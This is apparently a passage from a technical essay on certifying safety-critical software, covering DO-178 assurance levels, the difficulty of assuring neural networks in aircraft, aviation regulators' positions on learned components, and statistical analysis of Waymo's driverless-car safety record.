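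The FAA recognises three industry guides for this: ARP 4754 for the aircraft and its systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Under ARP 4754, engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct before anyone writes code to them. Under DO-178, a program's level, from A down to E, depends on the severity of the worst failure it could contribute to, and the level determines which objectives apply. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives the number of objectives in the 1992 edition, DO-178B.

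| Level | Worst failure condition | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 | every condition in every decision |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 | every outcome of every decision |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | every statement |
| D | minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 | no coverage requirement |

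The current edition, DO-178C, keeps these levels and the rules in the last column. At the higher levels, someone other than the person who did the work must do many of the checks.

The objectives cover the whole path from the requirements to the finished program. Reviewers check that the software requirements agree with the system requirements, that the design follows from the software requirements, and that each piece of code has a requirement behind it. The last check is difficult to apply to a trained neural network, because nobody wrote its individual steps. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing test or a missing requirement, or it may not belong in the program.

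The measure for Level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program should sound a warning if either of two sensors reads high and the aircraft is in the air. At Level B, two tests of this decision are enough, one in which the warning sounds and one in which it doesn't. Both could have the first sensor reading high and the second reading low, so a program that ignored the second sensor would pass. At Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes at least four of the eight possible combinations, including one with the aircraft in the air and only the second sensor reading high, which would expose the mistake.

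### Software in the fault tree

After a program has met its objectives, analysts must still decide how to represent it in the fault tree. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes two common practices. Some analysts leave the software unquantified, which is consistent with the industry's guide to safety assessment, and others enter an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹.

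He gives the example of a system that fails if part C fails or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails one time in 100 and part C one time in 100,000. With the tiny figure for the program, almost all of the calculated risk comes from C, so engineers would work on improving C. If the best supportable figure for the program were one in 100, it would fail together with its backup one time in 10,000. That is ten times the risk from C, so the money spent on C would have been misspent.

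Rushby questions whether we can infer a failure probability from the assurance level, such as one in a billion for Level A. For this to work, the eight objectives added between Level C and Level B would have to make failures a hundred times rarer, and the one objective added between Level B and Level A, MC/DC testing, would have to make them a hundred times rarer again. Nobody has shown that MC/DC testing does this, and the tests are a poor way to find out, because testers choose them to exercise the code and not to match the mix of inputs in service.

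A good track record doesn't justify the conversion either. If a development method has produced *n* successful programs out of *n*, and the analyst began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier programs succeeded, the estimated probability that the next one will succeed is 92 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the next program is the same sort of problem as the last ten, and nobody has a measure of how similar two software projects are.

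### Rates that testing can support

Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, argues that companies should stop claiming extremely low failure rates for software. He reports that good practice leaves fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines of code. The best result he knew of was 0.04 per 1,000, on a smart-card project of 100,000 lines, which implies about four defects. He sees no way for a developer who knows this to start out with the confidence that a very low failure rate requires.

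The evidence supports Ladkin on the very low rates. His defect counts are weaker evidence, because a count of four defects could include anything from a misspelt message to a fault that causes a crash. Omitting the number for software is also a problem, because a blank in a fault tree has the same effect as a zero, as it does for pilot error. Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software where engineers treat other risks numerically. They accept that this leaves some systems with requirements that nobody can show they meet.

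Testing can measure modest failure rates. Rushby puts the practical limit at about one failure in 10,000, if the test inputs occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. By the usual rule, supporting that rate takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. In the 1990s, analysts used this kind of testing to estimate the reliability of the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

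This method suits a protection system because the system seldom has to act. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares three kinds of critical software by the number of times each would have to work. Those numbers in the table come from the paper, and the rest are calculated for a 90 percent chance of never failing.

| System | Times it must work | Highest tolerable failure rate | Failure-free tests for 95 percent confidence |
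|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 1 in 570 | 1,700 |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners over 30 years | 3.6 million | 1 in 34 million | 100 million |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | 1 in 28 billion | 85 billion |

A computer could finish the tests needed for the reactor in days or weeks, but each test for the airliner would have to represent a whole flight.

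The estimate is only as good as the match between the tests and real use. If the simulated accidents don't resemble the one that eventually happens, thousands of successful tests prove little. Testers also need an automatic way of knowing the right answer, and test hardware that behaves like the real thing. Ashmore suggests that for small programs they could avoid having to match real use by trying every possible input. He calculates that a program that reads three small whole numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core computer could test within a day.

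### The chance that a program has no faults

The people who build and approve life-critical software mostly don't think in failure rates. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, they see an extra check as making it more likely that no dangerous fault is left. Rushby, crediting Bev Littlewood with the idea, treats this as the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, however long it runs. A program can match its requirements and still not be perfect, because the requirements may be wrong.

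A perfect program can't fail, so

P(program fails) = P(program has a fault) × P(it fails, given a fault) ≤ P(program has a fault)

If an assessor is justifiably 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults, there is at least a 90 percent chance that it will never fail dangerously, however many aircraft the manufacturer sells. By contrast, Bertolino and Strigini calculate that a program with a failure rate of one in 10 million flights would have only a 70 percent chance of operating without failure for the life of the airliner fleet they consider. A claim that software has no dangerous faults also fits the FAA's wording for catastrophic conditions, which should not be expected to occur in the life of an aircraft type.

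The idea is most useful for pairs of systems. Aircraft often have a complicated main program and a simple monitor that watches it and steps in if something goes wrong. Their failure rates can't just be multiplied together, because an input that defeats one may well defeat the other. But Rushby and Littlewood argue that the main program's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor has any fault, because whether it has one was settled when its developers finished it and doesn't vary from one input to the next. If the main program fails once in 10,000 demands and the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of having a fault, the pair fails at most once in 100 million demands.

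This may help to explain why, as Rushby notes, the aviation guides allow a Level C program with a Level A monitor to count as a Level A system. Multiplying the two figures still needs care, because an assessor who has misunderstood the hazard may be too confident in both programs and so get both figures wrong.

Getting the second figure is harder. Rushby thinks that formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, could justify claiming a one in 10,000 chance of a fault in a simple monitor. He worries less about an error in the proof software than about a specification that doesn't mean what its author thought. To support the same claim from track record alone, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would require about 10,000 similar programs, all without faults. Nobody has such a record, so the figure rests on expert judgment.

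A claim of 90 percent is much easier to defend. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible for a very simple and thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a proof that excludes one specific kind of failure. They think such a claim is hopeless for large commercial software. They warn that being 99 percent sure software is perfect gives no information about how bad it might be if it is not. The guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy its first flight, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. Bertolino and Strigini would therefore keep statistical testing even where the case for perfection is strong.

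The step-by-step argument for new aircraft needs a starting confidence of only about ninety percent, even though the failure target is one in a billion. Level A is probably best understood as part of that argument, in which the checks justify the early flights and those flights then justify more.

### What flight software has done in service

Investigators do not appear to have blamed any fatal airliner crash on code that departed from its requirements. If that is right, fatal coding errors of all kinds together happen less than once in 200 million hours, since large jets flew about 600 million hours in the past decade without one. No test campaign could give nearly as strong a result. But like the accident record as a whole, it is much weaker evidence about any one program. It also can't show how much DO-178 contributed, since no comparable fleet has flown without it.

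Rushby considers bad requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical software and cites investigations of several aircraft incidents. In one, off Western Australia in 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched down suddenly after its flight computers acted on false data from one sensor unit, and more than a hundred people were hurt. The software that pushed down the noses of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed also behaved as its designers had specified. DO-178 would not have caught the faulty requirements, because its checks start from the requirements that the system's designers provide.

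Those crashes count fully against a claim that software is perfect. Of the eight large jet types introduced since 2007, one had a software flaw that killed people. The track-record formula, adjusted for one failure in eight, gives the next type an 80 percent chance of having no such flaw. Eight types is a tiny sample, but this is one of the few estimates of its kind based on counting. The remaining 20 percent chance of a flaw is far higher than the one in 10,000 that Rushby hopes for in a simple monitor.

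## Learned components in aircraft

A flight program can meet its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. Engineers never write most of the detailed requirements for a learned component. Instead, they choose a function, collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples.

Manufacturers want learned components mainly for jobs that are hard to specify, such as finding a runway in a camera image. In FAA-sponsored research, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown (*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*). Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle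 at which it is pointing. A flight computer combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft. The researchers assumed that a failure would be catastrophic, so the software would have to meet Level A.

### Which checks survive training

A learned component can still have a requirement for its function. Paul and colleagues require their system to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, and one level down they set nearly the same requirement for the network. At the lowest level, where ordinary software has a requirement for each step of the calculation, they instead require the training data to include every known variation, apart from deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. None of these requirements includes a permitted error, which a real project would have to add.

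Engineers can trace a requirement to a neural network as a whole, but not to its individual weights. A reviewer can ask what a line in an altitude program is for. The runway network has about 2,300 weights, and the only explanation for each is that its value reduced the average error during training. Paul and colleagues accept that engineers can't always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements.

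Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and almost worthless. A network runs on a short program that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. One image will usually execute every line and both outcomes of the check for negative numbers. Testers could report full coverage after a handful of images, but coverage measures only the code, and the network's behaviour is in its weights. They could instead require each neuron (a unit that adds up weighted inputs) to be both on and off during the tests. That would not require them to test every combination of on and off. The runway network has 32 neurons between its inputs and outputs, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations.

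| Step for ordinary software | What remains after training |
|---|---|
| Requirement for the function | survives |
| Detailed requirements for each step | requirements on the training data |
| Trace from requirement to code | stops at the network as a whole |
| Structural coverage | easy to reach, says little about behaviour |
| Review by someone who can read the logic | works for the program that runs the network, not for the weights |
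| Tests against the requirements | survive, but give an error rate instead of a pass |
| Check that the installed version matches the tested one | survives |

For learned components, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which covers how developers collect the data, train the model and check it on data it has not seen. The idea came out of a project with Daedalean, a start-up in Zurich, whose later report is *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). Developers have to show that the data are correct and represent the conditions in service. They can check whether the labels are correct. But Paul and colleagues expect the operating conditions of most such components to be "unbounded", which makes it much harder to show that the data are representative.

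The lost steps justified the starting confidence in the step-by-step argument for early flights. Nobody can start out 90 percent sure that a network is free of faults when its developers expect it to be wrong on some images. The argument could instead start from confidence in a low failure rate, but someone would then have to estimate that rate.

### Why accuracy on test images is not a failure rate

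EASA asks developers of learned components to choose measurements that give an empirical probability for each relevant failure mode. This is reasonable, since a network can be tested on millions of images, but converting errors per image into failures per hour is difficult.

A network that is wrong on one image in 1,000 and processes ten images a second will be wrong on about 36 images an hour. If the errors are independent, each will last a tenth of a second, and the flight computer can ignore it. Five wrong images in a row would then occur about once in 28 billion hours, well within the limit for a catastrophic condition.

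Successive images are nearly identical, so a network that is wrong on one is likely to be wrong on the next. If a wet runway at dusk causes 30 seconds of continuous errors, at 10 images per second the network gets 300 images in a row wrong. A network that is 99.9 percent accurate could do this about once every eight hours, and its accuracy figure would be the same if those errors were isolated.

Images from the same landing are also correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. Paul and colleagues used 26,396 test images from a flight simulator, taken at one per second. If a landing roll takes 30 seconds, that is equal to about 880 landings. Even if the network had made no dangerous errors, the usual rule would show only that it fails on fewer than one landing in about 290. All the images also came from a single simulated runway, at Grant County International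 Airport in Washington State.

The developers measured average squared error, which is sensible to minimise in training but a poor guide to safety. On afternoon images, the network trained on all conditions had an error of 3.7. Ignoring errors in heading, that could mean that every estimate was 1.9 metres out, which might be harmless, or that 999 estimates in 1,000 were perfect and the other was 61 metres out, which would put the aircraft on the grass.

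Operating conditions can also drift from the training data. The table gives the average squared error of networks trained on images taken in one kind of light and tested on images taken in another.

| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under cloud | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
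| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on morning images did 45 times worse at night. Training on everything helped a great deal, but the error at night was still about five times the error in the morning. The average error therefore depends on how many night images the testers included, and a cargo airline that flies mostly at night would see much larger errors than the average. The table doesn't include snow or fog. Paul and colleagues also list sensor updates and recalibration among the things that can shift the inputs over time.

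The last difficulty affects all software, including learned components. Every aircraft of the type carries the same weights, so if a repainted runway causes an error on one aircraft, it will probably do so on all of them. Retraining can fix this for the whole fleet at once, but it may change every weight. Littlewood's advice to treat repaired software as a new program applies even more strongly to a retrained network, because nobody can argue that the change affected only one part of the code.

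### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Regulators find these bounds attractive because they seem to guarantee performance beyond the sample of cases that testing covers. EASA includes them among its objectives for learning assurance.

One of the simplest bounds counts how many different networks the training procedure could have produced. The more there are, the greater the chance that one of them fits the training images by luck. If storing the network takes *k* bits and it trained on *n* independent images, then with 95 percent confidence its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by no more than

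√((0.69k + 3) / 2n)

The runway network's 2,300 weights take up about 73,000 bits at ordinary precision, and the developers trained it on 179,327 images. The margin comes to 0.38, so if the network were right on every training image, the bound would guarantee that it is wrong on no more than 38 percent of new ones.

For an ordinary image-recognition network with 25 million weights and the same data, the margin is about 39, or 3,900 percent. An error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so this margin guarantees nothing. Collecting enough data to fix this is impractical. Even for the tiny runway network, reducing the margin to one in 100,000 would take about 250 trillion images, or eight million years at one per second.

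More refined methods give tighter bounds. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an upper bound of about 16 percent on the error rate of a network that classified handwritten digits, when its error on test images was about 3 percent. This was progress, because earlier bounds for networks of that kind had usually been too loose to guarantee anything. But the bound was still about five times the measured error on an easy problem, and certification would need bounds many orders of magnitude lower.

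A fresh test set gives a much tighter bound than any of these. With 26,396 independent images, the same kind of formula gives a margin of 0.75 percentage points, and if the network makes no errors, the bound is one in 8,800. Engineers who have test data therefore gain little from a bound based on training data. EASA considers methods for bounds in unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, even less mature.

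All of these guarantees assume that the images are independent and come from the same conditions as those in service. Neither assumption held in the previous section's examples, and mathematical analysis of the training set cannot predict whether conditions in service will differ, for example because of snow.

### What verification has proved about small networks

Some neural networks can be proved to give correct outputs for every input in a given range, including untested inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original design looked up manoeuvres in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too big for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

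In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of these networks. Each neuron is either on or off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a computer can check exactly. Three hundred neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ patterns, so Reluplex rules out most of them without examining each one.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the 45 networks will never advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They proved several other properties for one or more networks, and one proof took about 50 hours of computing. For one property, Reluplex found an input on which a network gave advice that the property ruled out, a mistake that ordinary tests could easily have missed. Reluplex also ran out of time on some checks.

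These results are much stronger than any test could give, but they depend on two features of ACAS Xu. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so an engineer can write "close, straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers, and its table provides a correct answer to compare with. A network that reads camera images has neither feature. Nobody can write down, as a condition on pixels, which images show a runway two metres to the left, and such a condition would make the network largely unnecessary.

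For images, researchers usually prove only that small changes to one particular image will not change the output by much. By 2025 the best tools could prove this for some networks with millions of weights, but not for every image an aircraft might see. Such a proof also doesn't show that the output is correct. If the network misjudges an image, the proof shows that it will also misjudge very similar ones.

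Keeping a network small enough to verify can make it worse at its job. The people who built the runway network wanted to analyse it with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, so they shrank each picture from 32,768 pixels to 128 by averaging the brightest pixels in each block. This made the analysis easier but removed nearly all the detail that might distinguish a centre line from a stripe of sunlight.

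Verification is most convincing where a learned component replaces a calculation that engineers already know how to specify, but manufacturers are mostly interested in learned components for tasks that engineers don't know how to specify.

### Monitors and simple backups

If nobody can show that the network is reliable enough, another part of the aircraft can monitor it and take over when it goes wrong. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) favours this approach, in which engineers trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military aircraft, likewise concludes that the risks from AI may be difficult to quantify and that it can't currently prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation".

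Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one landing in 10,000, and a monitor misses one error in 10,000. The combined rate is one uncaught error in 100 million landings only if the monitor's misses are independent of the network's errors, the same condition that applied to the two hydraulic pumps. A common kind of monitor rejects images that don't look like the training data, such as those from a lens covered in mud. If one in ten of the network's dangerous errors happens on an image that looks ordinary, the monitor will miss all of those. The rate is then one uncaught error in 100,000 landings, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent.

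Paul and colleagues describe this kind of error. Their system filters out abnormal images, but they acknowledge that the network may still give a wrong answer on a normal image unlike any in its training. They don't think requirements on the network can prevent this, so they rely on the flight computer, which must raise an alarm if the estimates from the three cameras all disagree for ten cycles in a row. But they considered only one trained model, and if all three channels run copies of it, low sun on a wet runway could push the three estimates the same way. The wrong estimates would then agree, and the flight computer would not raise the alarm. Training three different networks would help somewhat, although Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed that separate teams still make mistakes on the same hard inputs.

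A monitor's miss rate is also hard to measure. Reducing one network error in 10,000 landings to one uncaught error in a billion requires a monitor that misses at most one error in 100,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the monitor would have to catch all of about 300,000 dangerous network errors. At one error per 10,000 landings, collecting them would take 3 billion landings, as many as testing the whole system directly. Engineers can create errors artificially in a simulator, but then they learn only how the monitor handles the errors they thought of.

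False alarms matter too. If the monitor hands over to the backup on one landing in 100, the backup must fail less than once in 10 million uses, or its failures alone will use up the allowance of one in a billion.

A better monitor checks the network's result without using the image. For example, many runways transmit a radio beam along the centre line, and a short conventional program could compare the aircraft's position in the beam with the network's estimate. The program and the network would then fail for largely different reasons. The program might also be simple enough for someone to claim, following Rushby, that it probably has no faults at all, in which case the multiplication is valid. However, an aircraft with a trustworthy radio beam has little need for the camera. Learned vision is most useful at runways without such equipment, where there is also the least to check it against.

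EASA asks for similar monitoring. Developers must define the conditions they designed the component for, detect when inputs fall outside them, and keep the aircraft safe when that happens. EASA accepts that this monitoring is fairly simple for a few sensor readings and much more complicated for images.

### Where the regulators stand

No regulator had a complete set of binding rules for learned components by October 2026. EASA has gone furthest. Its concept paper of March 2024 gives guidance on components that assist a pilot or act under the pilot's supervision. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which the training examples include the right answers, only for items at Level C or below, and unsupervised learning only for items at Level D. Developers also can't lower the level of one item inside the learned part by relying on another item there to catch its errors.

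In June 2026 EASA published a proposed new issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. Separately, in November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's summary for a September 2026 conference lists only the first proposal (EASA, 2026).

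The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the agency acknowledged that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss certification early, and to be directly involved in these projects because they are novel. The study by Paul and colleagues is part of the FAA's search for a method. It replaces the usual checks with an argument that the design matches what people need, that the product matches the design, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. But each step still needs evidence, and the study gives no failure probability. It carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

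In 2019, SAE International, a U.S.-based engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European partner for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee to write a machine learning equivalent of DO-178, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as covering only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. For air traffic control software, the draft allows one level higher than EASA's paper does.

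The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. An older version of the committee's page listed December 2025 as the target for publication. The committee later moved the target to June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026, with supporting documents planned for June 2027.

The committee states in its presentation that a model in service is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also states that safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a model that everyone expects to be wrong on some inputs is not correct in the sense that DO-178 engineers use the word. The second statement is more accurate, and it leads back to the question of how many errors are acceptable, and how often.

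The highest severity class for which EASA or the draft standard would currently accept a learned component in an aircraft is major, which corresponds to Level C. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have approved one for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Paul and colleagues' system is classed as catastrophic only on paper, and their previous case study was at Level D, for minor failures.

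This ceiling is sensible, though the regulators may have chosen it for other reasons. About 300,000 failure-free hours can support the limit for a major condition, and a company could plausibly collect those with a trial fleet in which the component runs but doesn't control anything. The limit for a hazardous condition requires about 30 million.

The weak point is how failures are classified. A landing aid's failure might be classified as major on the assumption that the pilot will notice when the aid is wrong. The same assumption failed on the 737 MAX. EASA warns in its conference paper that people may trust such systems too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

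## What driverless-car mileage shows

No regulator appears to have approved a learned component where its failure could destroy an airliner, so no such component has a service record. Driverless cars do have one. They rely on neural networks to recognise their surroundings, their mistakes can kill people, and one company's fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

### How many miles would be enough

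Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the usual bound for failure-free operation, showing with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes

3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

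without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

That claim takes the fewest miles to support. Measuring the death rate requires counting deaths, and the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. An estimate within 20 percent of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence, requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers takes 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The same chance of detecting a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion miles.

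Showing a low enough injury rate takes far fewer miles, because people report about 70 injuries for every death. By the same method, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in total when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars to the public.

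### The record so far

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the next six months.

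Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that counts every crash its own cars are in has to use the per-vehicle rate for humans too.

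On this basis, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had three, about 95 percent fewer. An earlier peer-reviewed study by the company covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025), found 85 percent fewer serious injuries. The improvement from 85 to 95 percent could easily be chance, since both figures rest on a few crashes.

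The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas.

| Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | 95 percent interval |
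|---|---|---|---|
| 271.3 million, company's count | serious injury or death | 95 percent | 85 to 99 |
| 271.3 million, company's count | airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82 percent | 77 to 85 |
| 271.3 million, company's count | any injury | 82 percent | 79 to 85 |
| 50 million, IIHS count | serious enough to report to police | 68 percent | 60 to 75 |
| 50 million, IIHS count | non-fatal injury | 81 percent | 68 to 89 |

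The intervals in the first three rows are Poisson intervals calculated from the company's counts. They are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human rate.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo conducted the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent, but the claims come from people seeking money from the company, who have no reason to play down a crash.

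### What reviewers object to

Nearly all of this evidence relies on data from Waymo. American regulators require every operator to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without mileage, nobody can know how often other companies' cars crash. Even the independent researchers had to use Waymo's mileage and its written accounts of its crashes.

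Teoh and colleagues read those accounts and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 159 of the 736 crashes, across all operators, to the police. This sensibly excludes scraped bumpers that a human driver would never mention, but it depends on complete accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the same kind of reports and compared its answers with the coded data that operators also file. In 20 of 112 crashes where an airbag went off, the account left this out and the model classed the crash as too minor to report. In 26 crashes, the coded data indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model identified only seven of them from the text. Teoh and colleagues reduced the problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable.

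The human baseline is the biggest source of disagreement. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at about 1.5. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and focuses on the busy areas where its cars operate. The IIHS comparison for San Francisco, which includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, found only 35 percent fewer reportable crashes. Comparing Waymo's own injury count with the IIHS rate of 1.5, without correcting for unreported crashes, lowers the reduction from 82 percent to about 55 percent. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, but its cars still have far fewer injury crashes.

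Both baselines are averages over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not make a car "safe". According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, the death rate for everyone else is about 0.64 per 100 million miles. Showing that a car matches that rate would take about 470 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million.

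Many of the driverless cars were also empty, and Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. But empty cars can't explain much of the reduction in airbag deployments, because Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

Analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Both comparisons leave out freeways, and the cities get almost no snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles for human drivers either.

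Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a case to which both gaps apply. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The same article reviews 78 crashes, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The omitted crashes therefore seem unlikely to reverse the result, though a cautious driverless car can cause accidents without being in them.

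### Deaths

Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference.

In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the RAND figure, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

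Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes. Zero or one would be good evidence that the driverless cars kill less often, but three would not, since human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo's comparison counts three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so between zero and three of them were fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another.

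Cars that caused so few serious injuries probably kill people at a lower rate than human drivers do. The company has also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These are reasons to expect fewer deaths, but neither is a measured death rate.

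### When the software changes

Lorenzo Strigini, in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. But Waymo has changed its software and hardware and moved into new cities, and its totals combine all of these versions.

Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired software would count only the miles since the last change. Waymo's fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month, so if Waymo released new software monthly, an assumption made here for illustration, each release would cover about that distance. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes, three or four serious ones, and a one-in-three chance of a fatal one. One month would be plenty to show that a release causes fewer injuries than human drivers. It would barely be enough for serious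 injuries, even if none occurred, and would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions when they study car safety features, and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. It also says that each release must pass its own approval process, and that the mileage is a check on that process. The second argument is stronger, because a process that has produced many good releases will probably produce another. But that inference depends on the number of good releases rather than the number of miles driven. By Littlewood and Strigini's track-record formula, 50 good releases out of 50 would give the next one a 98 percent chance of being good.

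The remaining 2 percent matters because every car gets the same software. A release ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause a fatal crash about every eight days at the current mileage. The company would probably notice within weeks and withdraw it, but several people would have died by then.

### From miles to hours

To compare cars with aircraft, the rate per mile has to become a rate per hour. At an average of 30 miles an hour,

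1.09/100,000,000 × 30 ≈ 3.3/10,000,000

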